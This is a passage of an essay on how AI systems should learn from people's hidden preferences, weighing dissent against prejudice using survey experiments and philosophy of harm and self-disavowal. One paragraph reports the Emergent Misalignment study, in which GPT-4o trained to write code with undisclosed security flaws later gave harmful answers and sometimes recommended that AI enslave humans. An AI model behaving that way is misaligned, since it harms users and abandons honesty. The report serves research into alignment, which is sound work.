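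Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and the people most afraid of exposure may have declined. Participants closely resembled the wider population of professors in age, sex, rank and politics, but they could still differ in candour. The survey also measures what psychologists believe, and Clark and colleagues take no position on whether any of the conclusions is true.

Most participants opposed using moral concerns as grounds for suppressing research. Asked how legitimate various reasons were for retracting a paper, they gave the risk of harm to vulnerable groups an average of 30 out of 100, compared with 99 for data fraud. Other surveys have found more support for sanctions. According to *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, between 9 and 25 per cent of academics in the United States, Britain and Canada supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who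 reported controversial findings, as did 43 per cent of PhD students. A fairly small minority in favour of sanctions could be enough to keep the researcher silent.

A more practical criterion is whether a belief responds to evidence, because a designer can test this without knowing whether the belief is true. Suppose two people are both 80 per cent sure of a claim, which is odds of 4 to 1. They then read a sound study whose result is four times as likely if the claim is false. Their odds should fall to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. If one stays at 80 and the other drops to about 50, the one who drops is treating the claim as a question about the world. An equally strong study supporting the claim should instead raise them from 80 to 94 per cent, and someone who updates only on supportive studies is using evidence selectively.

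This criterion treats political sides alike, but it doesn't reliably sort dissent from prejudice. A citizen may be right that their government is lying about the war and still hold that belief stubbornly. A person who dislikes a minority may update sensibly on every crime statistic they read, but read only about that minority's crimes. The criterion is better for deciding how much a system should trust a belief than whether anyone should hear it, because Mill's reasons for listening also apply to false and stubborn beliefs.

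It also helps to know whether a preference depends on a belief. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) discusses a method, credited to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, of asking people what they would prefer if their belief were false. For example, someone who wants illegal immigrants deported because they believe that immigrants commit more crime could say whether they would still want this if immigrants committed less. Kazeev and Phan consider this method an improvement on ordinary ratings, but point out that people's existing opinions can influence their answers.

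### A floor that preferences cannot override

Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should stop treating people's combined preferences as the target. They would train AI for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within three constraints that hold regardless of popularity.

- Accuracy means agreement with reality, which developers can measure with forecasting scores and tests of calibration.
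- Honesty means that a model doesn't state or imply what its own internal probabilities indicate is false.
- Lawfulness means supporting predictable rules that apply to everyone, for example by refusing to help with bribery or fabricated evidence.

An assistant could therefore write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. It also couldn't tell a patient a comforting lie, even if that made them more likely to take their medicine. Beyond this minimum, Kazeev and Phan want AI to adapt to local language and customs, and to present a range of reasonable views where people weigh values such as economic growth and conservation differently.

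As evidence, they cite views that many people hold openly. About 30 per cent of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. A model that faithfully represented local opinion would have to go along with such views or override them, and Kazeev and Phan think developers should override them openly.

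One commercial objection to the proposal is that users may choose a more flattering product. Kazeev and Phan reply that AI companies already treat flattery as a defect to fix, even though training on approval produces it, and that technology can change what people expect. Another objection is that preferences have democratic legitimacy. They answer that a fair procedure can still produce bad norms, as majorities have often done, and that in practice the preferences shaping a model come from whichever annotators the budget covered.

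Critics may also say that the floor reflects Western Enlightenment values. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of it comes from within some tradition, but argue that each part has a benchmark outside popular opinion. For example, a forecast is right or wrong whatever people prefer. A rival proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, would align AI with what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. Kazeev and Phan object that nobody can yet work out what that is, whereas developers can already measure accuracy. They also worry that an idealised humanity might approve of well-meant deception, which their honesty constraint forbids.

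The floor works well for factual disputes. A model held to accuracy would assess the researcher's claim on the evidence, even if the claim was unpopular, and would not repeat a government's false statements about a war. Kazeev and Phan say that if a law required the model to assert such statements, the developer would have to obey or leave the market.

The constraints are much less effective against hostility that involves no false statement. Kazeev and Phan say that their floor forbids reproducing a population's misogyny, but also that values about gender roles have no external benchmark. A labeller who prefers colder answers about women, or an employee who disapproves of a gay manager, may have said nothing inaccurate, dishonest or illegal. Requiring lawfulness can even favour prejudice over dissent. Kazeev and Phan recognise that some laws are unjust, but a state can enforce slavery or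 a ban on homosexuality quite predictably, and someone who helped a slave escape was breaking the law.

### Does "prejudice" only mean what a norm forbids?

A content rule that excludes prejudice also assumes that designers can recognise prejudice independently of local opinion. In 2002, Crandall, Eshleman and the psychologist Laurie O'Brien found that the prejudice people express towards different groups correlates almost perfectly with what their own group's norms permit. If norms shape people's sense of acceptable hostility this closely, people may in practice use the word "prejudice" for whatever hostility their norms currently forbid. If labellers in the gay man's town were asked to remove prejudiced ratings, they would probably keep the ones that express contempt for gay people, because they would see that contempt as ordinary decency.

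The finding concerns what people express, and someone can keep a dislike to themselves after the norm turns against it. So it doesn't prove that prejudice is just the breaking of a norm. Psychologists in this tradition also use the word "prejudice" for hatred of rapists, which no norm forbids.

That broad definition avoids the circularity but is no use as a filter, because few designers would want to discard hostility of that kind. They would have to limit the rule to unjustified hostility, and the easiest way to decide what is unjustified is to consult the prevailing norm. Dworkin's rule is less exposed to this problem, because whether a preference is about other people's lives doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of it. The rule therefore treats the abolitionist's concern for the slaves the same way as the park residents' pleasure in keeping the minority out.

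## Sorting by harm, and learning a view without acting on it

Sorting views by harm would separate the abolitionist's concern for the slaves from the park residents' hostility, since acting on the concern would free people and acting on the hostility would shut people out of a park. A designer could also treat the same view differently at different stages, because collecting an opinion, announcing how common it is and acting on it can do very different amounts of harm.

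### What counts as a harm

Mill gave the classic version in *On Liberty*, where he argued that society may use force or social pressure against a person only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not enough. He did not count other people's disgust as harm. He wrote that a person's feeling for their own opinion and someone else's outrage at it are no more comparable than an owner's wish to keep a purse and a thief's wish to take it. On this principle, the gay man's desires harm nobody, however much they upset his neighbours.

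Mill judged speech by its likely effects in the circumstances. He thought a newspaper should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The opinion is the same in both cases, so Mill's test applies to the occasion on which an opinion is expressed, not to the opinion itself.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg made the principle more precise. For Feinberg, one person harms another by setting back their interests in a way that wrongs them, so a shop that loses customers to a better rival has not been harmed. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he accepts that the law may sometimes restrict conduct that is merely offensive, after weighing how intense the offence is and how easily people can avoid it against the value of the conduct. But he thought the offensiveness of an opinion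 was never enough to justify banning it, although an offensive way of expressing it might be. He also thought people who are upset only by knowing what others do in private have no grievance of their own. On Feinberg's terms, it would be very hard to object to a prejudice that someone confides to an anonymous survey.

Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, argues in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that hate speech is harmful as well as offensive. He imagines a Muslim man walking with his two young children in New Jersey, who turns a corner and finds a sign urging people not to serve Muslims or let them in. Waldron thinks the law should protect the man's assurance, meaning his confidence that others will treat him as an ordinary member of society, rather than his feelings. This assurance is a public good, like clean air, and many small acts can damage it. People who share the hostility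 also learn from the sign that they aren't alone. Critics say that banning such signs drives hatred underground. Waldron replies that this is largely the purpose of a ban, because isolated bigots find it harder to act together.

Ronald Dworkin would have ignored external preferences when adding up what people want, but he defended people's right to voice them. In his foreword to *Extreme Speech and Democracy* (2009), he argued that a majority may fairly impose a law only on people who have had the chance to speak against it. So if the state forbids bigots to argue against an anti-discrimination law, they can complain that the law has no proper authority over them. Waldron answers that legitimacy is a matter of degree, and that hate speech laws usually leave people free to make much the same point in moderate language.

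Waldron's answer is convincing about street signs, since a person can oppose a law without putting up a sign, but it is less convincing as a defence of never finding out what people think. Dworkin's combination of views suggests that one could instead hear a preference and then decline to satisfy it.

### Recording, publishing and acting

Recording a hidden view mainly endangers the person who holds it. Publishing how common the view is can harm the people it is about and others who secretly share it. A system that acts on the view can harm anyone whose life the system influences.

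| Hidden view | Recording it | Publishing how common it is | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen's opposition to a war | Dangerous if the state can get the records | Probably good, because opponents learn that they have company | Probably good if it helps end an unjust war |
| A gay man's orientation | Dangerous if his neighbours can get the records | Could reassure other gay people, or start a search for them | Good if it means giving him advice that suits him |
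| An employee's disapproval of a gay manager | Embarrassing if colleagues find out | Could embolden others who share it | Harmful if it affects the manager's job |

Recording the view is the most dangerous stage in the cases of the citizen and the gay man, but in the manager's case it is acting on the view. A developer who screens views only when collecting them would therefore miss the main benefit of the harm test. List experiments make recording less dangerous, but they don't make the published total any safer.

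### When people learn how common a view is

An election result is a published count of private choices, so it can change what people think their neighbours believe. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, tested whether learning a result makes people more willing to express hostility to immigrants. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016, but Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city. Half read that Trump had won, and half read that Clinton had.

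The researchers then offered everyone $1 to authorise a $1 donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, and quoted its founder's opinion that European-American culture needs a clear European-American majority. Half the participants knew their choice would stay anonymous. The other half had reason to think people from their area would see it online, perhaps with their name.

In 2017, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (*Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020) brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area, and asked them anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Although 87 per cent said yes, the men guessed on average that only 63 per cent of their group would. The researchers showed half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a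 job-matching service for women.

| | Pittsburgh | Riyadh |
|---|---|---|
| News that half of the participants received | Trump won locally | The true level of support for women's work |
| What the other half received | News that Clinton won locally | No information |
| Estimate of how many local people hold the view | 43% without the news, 50% with it | 44% without the news, 57% with it (asked months later) |
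| People who acted on the view | 20% donated publicly without the news, 33% with it | 23.5% signed up without the news, 32.0% with it |
| People who acted on it anonymously | 30% without the news, 31% with it | Not tested |

In the Saudi study, researchers phoned the men three to five months later and matched 381 of them to their earlier answers. Among men who had seen the true figure, 16.2 per cent said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8 per cent of the others. For job interviews, the figures were 5.8 and 1.1 per cent. For employment outside the home, they were 9.4 and 7.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

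In both the Saudi and the American studies, people acted more readily on a view once they thought it was more popular, though most readers will welcome the Saudi result and fear the American one. In Pittsburgh, the news about Trump removed the gap between private and public giving without increasing private giving, so it seems to have led people to act publicly on hostility they already felt. In Riyadh, the effect was just as large among men who had supported women working from the start, which suggests that persuasion was not the main cause there either.

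In the Riyadh experiment, husbands decided whether to sign up, so it does not show what their wives wanted. Another experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues gives better evidence of this. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. When the company told some of them that 82 per cent of young married men supported women's work, the share who chose the malls rose from 18 to 33 per cent.

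The online appendix to *From Extreme to Mainstream* describes an earlier test, run in the two weeks before the 2016 election in eight states that a forecasting website thought Trump was certain to win. Among people who did not see the forecast, 54 per cent donated to the anti-immigration group anonymously, but only 34 per cent did when a researcher might contact them about their answers. Showing people the forecast closed the gap, with 47 per cent donating anonymously and 46 per cent donating when they might be contacted. In the week after Trump won, the researchers returned to some of the people who had not seen the forecast. This time, 49 per cent donated anonymously and 48 per cent did when they might be contacted.

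A third test, in the appendix, most closely resembles publishing a survey result. The researchers told some participants that a "very large proportion" of people in an anonymous survey wanted to bar Muslims from public office. Among those who weren't told this, 41 per cent donated to an anti-Muslim organisation in private and 29 per cent in public. Among those who were told, 35 per cent donated in private and 37 per cent in public. The evidence is weaker because each group had only about 95 people, and even the 12-point gap between private and public donations in the first group could be chance. The "very large proportion" was 42 per cent of 96 people who called themselves conservatives. A vague summary of a small, unrepresentative survey may therefore be enough to change what people are willing to do in public.

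Such news can also make an audience more lenient, much as social cover does. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 1,830 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had donated to the anti-immigration group. When the person had donated publicly in an area that Trump won, only 8 per cent of the Democrats gave them nothing. The figure was 18 to 22 per cent when the person had donated anonymously or lived in an area that Clinton won. The Democrats apparently thought a public donor in a Trump area might only be trying to fit in.

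### Which figures would be safe to publish?

Publishing how common a prejudice is won't necessarily spread it. Bursztyn and colleagues note that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. An accurate figure would have shown segregationists that they had less support than they thought.

The effect of publishing a figure therefore depends on the number people already have in mind. Coffman and colleagues estimated that 27 per cent of their sample would not be happy to have an openly gay manager. Publishing that estimate could embolden employees who feel this way if they think only 10 per cent of their colleagues agree, but make them more cautious if they think half do. The Saudi experiment fits this pattern. Sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 per cent among men who had not overestimated their group's support, but showed no clear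 change among those who had.

The choice of question matters too. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The students also underestimated support for women's work, but the pattern was markedly different when the questions were about how that work affects the family. Publishing the answer to a question about women's rights might therefore have a different effect from publishing the answer to a question about children.

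Publishing only the figures that seem likely to do good would not work for long. Once people knew that a developer withheld figures that might embolden bigots, they would take a missing figure as evidence that the prejudice was common. The developer could avoid this by deciding which questions to report before seeing any answers, but would then have to publish some unwelcome results.

### Learning everything and acting on part of it

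If most of the harm comes from publishing private views and acting on them, a system could learn them all and be selective only about which ones it publishes or acts on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defends a version of this in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

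Russell argues that such a machine would not become wicked by studying wicked people, any more than criminologists become criminals. In his example, an official takes bribes to pay for his children's education. The machine would learn that the official badly wants his children to do well and look for ways to help that do not hurt anyone else, rather than learn to take bribes itself. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell adds that machines could learn about people's motives from novels, as human readers do.

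A harder case is someone who wants another person to suffer for its own sake. Russell represents Alice's overall satisfaction as

w_A + C × w_B

where w_A is her own well-being, w_B is Bob's, and C measures how much she cares about him. If C is positive, she is happier when Bob does well. If it is negative, she is happier when he suffers. Russell follows Harsanyi here, and suggests that designers may reasonably have machines give such wishes no weight. The machine would still know about Alice's malice, which could help it protect Bob.

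Russell then adds envy and pride. Let E measure how much it bothers Alice when Bob is better off than she is, and P how much she enjoys being better off than Bob. Her satisfaction becomes

w_A + C × w_B − E(w_B − w_A) + P(w_A − w_B)

which rearranges to

(1 + E + P)w_A + (C − E − P)w_B

Suppose Alice mildly wishes Bob well, with C at 0.2, but E and P add up to 0.5. The weight on her own well-being is then 1.5 and the weight on Bob's is −0.3. She would make the same choices as a person without envy or pride whose C is −0.2, because −0.3 is to 1.5 as −0.2 is to 1. A machine that observed only these choices could not tell an envious friend from a mild sadist. If it ignored every negative weight on other people's well-being, it would also ignore the ordinary wish to be as well off as one's neighbours.

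*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell's later summary of the approach, lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the questions that still need research.

Learning more about a preference doesn't make it more acceptable. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that the philosopher David Hume thought a fully informed and rational person could still want to harm others. A system therefore needs some other rule for deciding which preferences to act on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would take that rule from norms suited to the system's role, such as general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate these norms to limit harm. This approach starts with the norms, whereas Russell's machine serves people's preferences with some exceptions.

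Hidden views are especially difficult for Russell's approach because he treats behaviour as the ultimate source of information about preferences. The citizen who opposes the war may attend rallies in support of it, and the gay man may marry a woman. A machine that took their behaviour at face value would wrongly conclude that they share their neighbours' preferences. It would need to account for social pressure, which it may not be able to do from behaviour alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the same behaviour is compatible with very different preferences, depending on what one assumes about how people choose. For example, someone could attend a rally out of enthusiasm for the war or fear of the police.

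### A preference about a manager, from survey to decision

Suppose a company uses an AI system to survey staff, report on morale and recommend promotions. One employee privately disapproves of having a gay manager.

Recording this disapproval does little harm as long as nobody can trace it to the employee. It may even help the manager. If the company learns that about a quarter of the staff feel the same way, it has reason to check whether their anonymous ratings of the manager are fair. A list experiment would be enough, since the company doesn't need names.

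Publishing the result to all staff is riskier. The manager would lose some of the assurance that Waldron wants to protect, and other employees might start to voice their own disapproval. But a gay employee deciding whether to come out might want to know the figure. The company could give it only to the people who check ratings for bias, though it would then be withholding it from the staff whom the prejudice affects.

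When the system recommends promotions, it should not rate the manager lower to please the employee. It can still satisfy some of what the employee wants. For instance, if the employee would rather not discuss sexuality at work, the system can leave them off the invitation list for a voluntary event without harming the manager.

The main advantage of separating learning a view from acting on it is that the company can follow all of these steps without deciding whether the employee's view is a religious conviction or contempt. It only has to judge the effects of a few possible actions, which is often easier than judging a motive nobody can see.

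### Who decides what is harmful?

People disagree about harm as well as about prejudice. A Saudi man who believes that children suffer when their mothers work would think the Riyadh experiment spread a harmful view. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* describes how some economists have sought a more objective standard by measuring welfare by people's ability to exercise certain core capabilities. If one of these is the ability to earn a living, a husband who keeps his wife at home harms her even if she has come to accept it. But somebody has to choose the capabilities, and the Saudi man might put a mother's care for her children above paid work.

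True claims can do harm too. If the researcher with the unpopular belief turned out to be right about an average difference between two ethnic groups, some employers might use the finding as an excuse to reject qualified applicants. A strict harm test could keep the finding out of an AI system's answers. It could also suppress an accurate report of war crimes if the report put soldiers in danger. Mill could distinguish between making a claim in a newspaper and making it to a mob, but a chatbot gives similar answers to millions of people and usually can't tell what any of them intend to do.

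Dissent often harms the people it is directed against. Abolition cost slaveholders a lot of money, and successful opposition to a war can end a general's career. Feinberg's definition counts only wrongful setbacks, which excludes the slaveholders' losses because they had no right to what they lost. But in a slave society, people disagreed about whether slaveholders had that right. A government at war can likewise describe its critics as a danger to the troops, and may sincerely believe it. If the designer relies on the prevailing idea of harm, the test will tend to protect whoever is already in power.

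### Can a trained model keep learning and acting apart?

Russell's machine has one component that estimates what people want and another that decides what to do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback separates the two less cleanly, because a reward model that learns a labeller's prejudice also rewards outputs that express it.

A developer could instead train one model to predict what different people would choose and use a separate model to score answers. The predictor could then learn that some people prefer demeaning answers without making such answers more likely. This would work best if the language model never trained on the predictor's output, because training on one task can unexpectedly change a model's behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful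 answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes recommended that AI enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Clearly labelling prejudiced material as an object of study might therefore help prevent a model from adopting the prejudice, although the experiment was not about prejudice.

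Even a clean separation could fail if someone later changed the system's purpose. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes a robot that watched a person choose between two buttons, only one of which was correct. In its helpful version, the robot used its knowledge of the person's preferences to guide them to the correct button. After the researchers changed one line of code, the robot suggested switching whenever the person headed for the correct button and did nothing when they headed for the wrong one.

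The robot needed the same knowledge to help the person as to hurt them. An assistant that had learned the gay man's orientation to give him better advice could expose him to the town if someone hostile took control of it. A developer's decision not to act on a view does not bind a later owner, so the developer may sometimes have good reason not to record even a harmless view.

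## Sorting by self-disavowal: whether people reject their own hidden view

Another test sorts hidden preferences by whether the people who hold them stand by them. The system learns a preference if its holder stands by it, and sets it aside if the holder sincerely rejects it. Self-disavowal is a person's sincere rejection of a desire or attitude they find in themselves. Sorting by harm instead requires the designer to predict what would happen if a system acted on people's views.

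The test works well for someone who feels hostile to a minority but wishes they didn't. It gives priority to the wish, unlike a rule that accepts every private view, and does so without requiring the designer to declare the hostility wrong. It also treats political sides alike, since conservatives and liberals can both disown a feeling. But outsiders can't easily check whether someone's rejection of their own view is sincere.

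### Wanting to have a desire

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known account of how people can side against their own desires. Sider summarises its terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be one's will, meaning the desire one acts on. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of someone who wants to want to concentrate on their work.

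Frankfurt illustrates the difference with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and not to take it, and sides with the second desire. Lecture notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that this addict can meaningfully describe the craving as "a force other than his own". The willing addict wants the drug and is happy to want it. The wanton addict may have conflicting desires too, but doesn't care which one he acts on.

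The person with the unwanted hostility resembles the unwilling addict, and an unashamed bigot resembles the willing one. Many people who rate AI answers may be closer to the wanton, because they have never asked themselves whether they approve of their preferences. The test as stated doesn't cover them. If the system learns every preference that nobody has rejected, it will pick up a great deal of unexamined prejudice. Limiting it to preferences that people have endorsed will exclude most of what they want, including harmless tastes that nobody thinks to endorse.

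It isn't obvious that a second-order volition should take priority. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that it is only one more desire, and that a person could be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to the craving. Frankfurt answered that people can commit themselves decisively to a desire, after which there is no point in asking whether they want to want it. This fits a person who has thought hard about their hostility and rejected it, but it fits less well when someone has never felt free to question the rejection itself.

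Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, raise Watson's question about AI. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and observe that it is unclear which layer should have authority when they conflict. One of their proposals is to judge an AI system's influence from the end of the story. Let τ be everything that happens to a person over some period, and θ the preferences they have when it ends. The system may only act in ways that keep

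D(τ, θ) ≤ ε

where D measures how much the person, looking back, would wish that things had gone differently, and ε is the regret that the designer is prepared to tolerate. This rule protects people from a system that satisfies a passing urge they later regret. It does less for the gay man in the hostile town if he ends up sharing the town's opinion, because he would then look back with approval on advice that helped him to hide.

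### Weighing a desire against its rejection

A person's disavowal of a preference can lower its weight without ruling it out. In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong says he wants an AI system to combine a person's many partial preferences into a utility function, a single numerical ranking of outcomes. Some of these are meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, such as the wish to be more generous. In his scheme, a meta-preference raises or lowers the weight of the preferences it is about. A strong desire can survive a weak meta-preference, and Armstrong gives love for a particular person and empathy for an enemy as examples of feelings that might deserve to survive.

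In the simplest version of this idea, the system subtracts the strength of the rejection from the strength of the desire, and ignores the desire if nothing is left.

| Hidden feeling | Strength | Strength of rejection | Weight it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild hostility that its holder deeply regrets | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| A gay man's desires, when he is half ashamed | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| A gay man's desires, when he is thoroughly ashamed | 8 | 9 | 0 |
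| Intense hatred that its holder slightly regrets | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Weighing counts the half-ashamed man's desires, which a strict veto would exclude, but it also counts most of the intense hatred. It still ignores the desires of the thoroughly ashamed man, who has the most to lose from this.

General resolutions, such as a wish to be free of bias, are also hard to apply to particular views. Armstrong suggests that the system could respond to such a wish by identifying which of the person's preferences are biases and giving those less weight. The employee who disapproves of a gay manager might sincerely want to be free of bias but regard the disapproval as a matter of faith. The disapproval would then keep its weight unless the system used the designer's idea of bias instead of the employee's, in which case the designer would be doing the sorting again.

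### How a system could ask

A system could ask someone who has privately expressed a view whether they think it is right to feel this way, whether they would stop feeling this way if they could, and whether an assistant acting for them should take the feeling into account.

The questions can have different answers. The gay man might see nothing wrong with his desires and want to lose them only because life in the town would then be safer. A system that asked only the second question would mistake his prudence for self-disavowal. Asking why he would choose to change should help, if he trusts the system enough to answer.

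Armstrong warns that questions can create preferences as well as reveal them, especially when the questioner gains from a particular answer. He therefore favours brief hypothetical questions that don't lead people into a long chain of reasoning or an unfamiliar state of mind. But many people would need a long chain of reasoning to find out whether they stand by a feeling.

*The bogus pipeline* (2020) describes two questionnaire scales that E. Ashby Plant and Patricia Devine published in 1998 to measure why people restrain prejudice in their responses to Black people. The internal scale measures motives that come from a person's own beliefs, with items about trying to act without prejudice because it matters to them personally. The external scale measures the wish to avoid a bad reaction from other people.

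Fear of disapproval and personal conviction are separate motives for restraining prejudice. *Slovak Version of Internal and External Motivation to Respond without Prejudice Scale* (2021) found that the two were uncorrelated in a Slovak sample. If half of a population scored high on each scale, independently of the other, then half of the people who fear disapproval would also restrain themselves out of conviction. A designer who knows only that someone fears disapproval can't tell from this whether they disown the feeling they are hiding.

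These scales could identify people who are likely to reject hostile feelings when they notice them. They also show an awkward consequence of the test. By that test, the system should set aside hostility that people hide out of conviction, because they have disowned it and are trying to overcome it, but learn hostility that people hide purely from fear, because they have not disowned it and would express it if they could.

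People who hold back out of fear also have a reason to say they do it out of conviction, because that sounds better. Researchers have sometimes used a bogus pipeline to counter this, a fake lie detector that persuades participants to be candid, but a developer could hardly deceive every labeller like this. A list experiment would avoid the deception, but it couldn't show the system which preferences to remove.

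### Quick choices and considered ones

A system might compare people's quick choices with the ones they make after thought, instead of asking whether they reject their own hidden view. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out that recommendation algorithms predict clicks when their designers hope to identify preferences, and that people can click mindlessly. If quick choices show more prejudice than careful ones, some of the prejudice in the data may be prejudice that people would reject on reflection.

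Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this with 981 people in the United States, who each chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly gave each recommendation a name that suggested the stranger's race and sex, so the films themselves could not explain a preference for one's own group. Some participants had five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds and a warning that this wasn't long. Others had 15 minutes and a message that this was plenty. The researchers trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same set of people. They repeated the experiment with 753 white men.

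They also audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, and users told the researchers that they react to these with little thought. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users consider these suggestions more carefully. The researchers compared posts by the poster's race in the United States, and by whether the poster was Hindu or Muslim in India.

| Advantage of a person's own group | Quick behaviour | Slower behaviour |
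|---|---|---|
| Film choices, first experiment | 3.1 percentage points | 1.4 points |
| Film choices, second experiment | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Algorithm's ranking, first experiment | 2.7 places | About 1 place |
| Algorithm's ranking, second experiment | 3.3 places | 1.9 places |
| Facebook, United States | 1.2 places | None detected |
| Facebook, India | 1.1 places | None detected |

The algorithms fit the theory better than the people do. In the second experiment, the participants showed no clear favouritism at either speed. Even in the first, chance could probably explain the difference between 3.1 and 1.4 points. Agan and colleagues argue that an algorithm makes a slight bias easier to detect, because it averages out much of the random variation across many choices. It can also enlarge the bias, since a small difference in the chance of a click can move a film several places up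 a list.

The Facebook results are closer to ordinary life but harder to interpret, because the two algorithms differ in more than the speed of the behaviour behind them. The users' own ratings are the most useful evidence for the self-disavowal test. The 662 American users rated how much they wanted to see each post, and on average rated posts from their own racial group and other groups about equally. But News Feed ranked their own group's posts higher, even when users had rated the posts similarly.

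Agan and colleagues think it unlikely that users gave fair-minded ratings to look good, because nobody had told them the study was about race, and none of the 50 users asked about its purpose guessed it. But the researchers didn't ask users whether they rejected a preference for their own group, so the study doesn't directly measure disavowal. It also doesn't address considered prejudice, since someone with a settled dislike of a minority can take 15 minutes to choose and still act on it.

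Agan and colleagues propose a correction in which a platform would ask a small sample of users how much they want to see various posts, and compare their answers with what they click. It would then predict which kinds of post people click more often or less often than they want to, and adjust everyone's rankings to match. The platform wouldn't have to specify which groups might suffer from bias.

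The same correction could hurt the gay man. If he lingers over a gay writer's posts but says in the survey that he would rather not see them, the platform would treat his lingering as a lapse and show him fewer of them.

### Where the test works and where it fails

The table sorts hidden views by whether they are worth hearing and whether their holders disown them. As before, it relies on some unargued judgments about which views are worth hearing.

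| | Holder stands by the view | Holder disowns the view |
|---|---|---|
| **Worth hearing** | Citizen who opposes a war. The system learns the view, which is right. | Gay man who has learned to despise his desires. The system ignores them, which is wrong. |
| **Not worth hearing** | Unashamed bigot. The system learns the hostility, which is wrong. | Person who wishes they felt no hostility. The system ignores it, which is right. |

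The citizen keeps quiet from fear of punishment and doesn't regret opposing the war, so the system learns that preference. The Democrat who opposes police cuts and the researcher with the unpopular claim probably belong in the same group. But any of them could be reclassified if they were persuaded to reject their own view. A government could convince the citizen that doubt is disloyal, without answering any argument against the war, and the system would then treat the citizen's opposition as suppressed prejudice.

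If the test shows that a person wants to be rid of their hostility toward a minority, the system can act on that wish as well as delete the hostile preference. For example, a news service might stop recommending stories that provoke the person's anger at the minority.

An unashamed bigot passes because the test doesn't assess whether a view is fair to the people it concerns. Suppose 20 of a hundred labellers prefer answers that demean a minority, and half of the 20 regret it. Ignoring those ten lowers the hostile share from 20 per cent to 11 per cent (ten of the remaining 90). That is an improvement, but the hostile labellers who remain are the ones most comfortable with their hostility. The employee who disapproves of a gay manager also passes if they see nothing to regret, whether their disapproval comes from religious conviction or contempt.

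The gay man fares worst if he is completely ashamed. He privately wants a relationship with a man but tells the system he wishes he did not, so it advises him on how to be content with a woman. His neighbours are proud of their opinion of gay people, so the system learns that opinion. The test was meant to let each person decide which of their own desires should count, but in this case the town decides which of his count.

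A designer might respond by treating disavowal as evidence of prejudice rather than as a rule for sorting views. Suppose a tolerant town and a hostile town each have 50 hidden dissenting views and 50 hidden prejudices. In the tolerant town, people disown 5 of the dissenting views and 20 of the prejudices, so a disowned view has an 80 per cent chance of being a prejudice. In the hostile town, they disown 30 of the dissenting views and 10 of the prejudices, so the chance is 25 per cent. If excluding a dissenting view is as harmful as including a prejudice, the designer should set disowned views aside in the tolerant town and learn them in the hostile one. But to calculate these percentages, the designer would already have to know which views were dissent and which were prejudice.

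### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a white boy, helps a man called Jim escape from slavery and believes this is wicked. As they near free territory, Huck sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two men looking for runaways ask whether Huck's companion is white or Black, and Huck says white. Afterwards he blames his weakness for failing to do what he thinks is right. A system that applied the self-disavowal test at that moment would discard his sympathy for Jim and keep his belief in returning slaves to their owners.

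In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett treats this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who told his officers that they had to overcome their natural feelings to murder Jews. Bennett thinks Himmler probably felt some sympathy too, but that his principles overrode it. He advises people to test their principles against their sympathies, while accepting that sympathies can also be mistaken. The self-disavowal test works only in the other direction, using people's principles to decide which of their feelings count.

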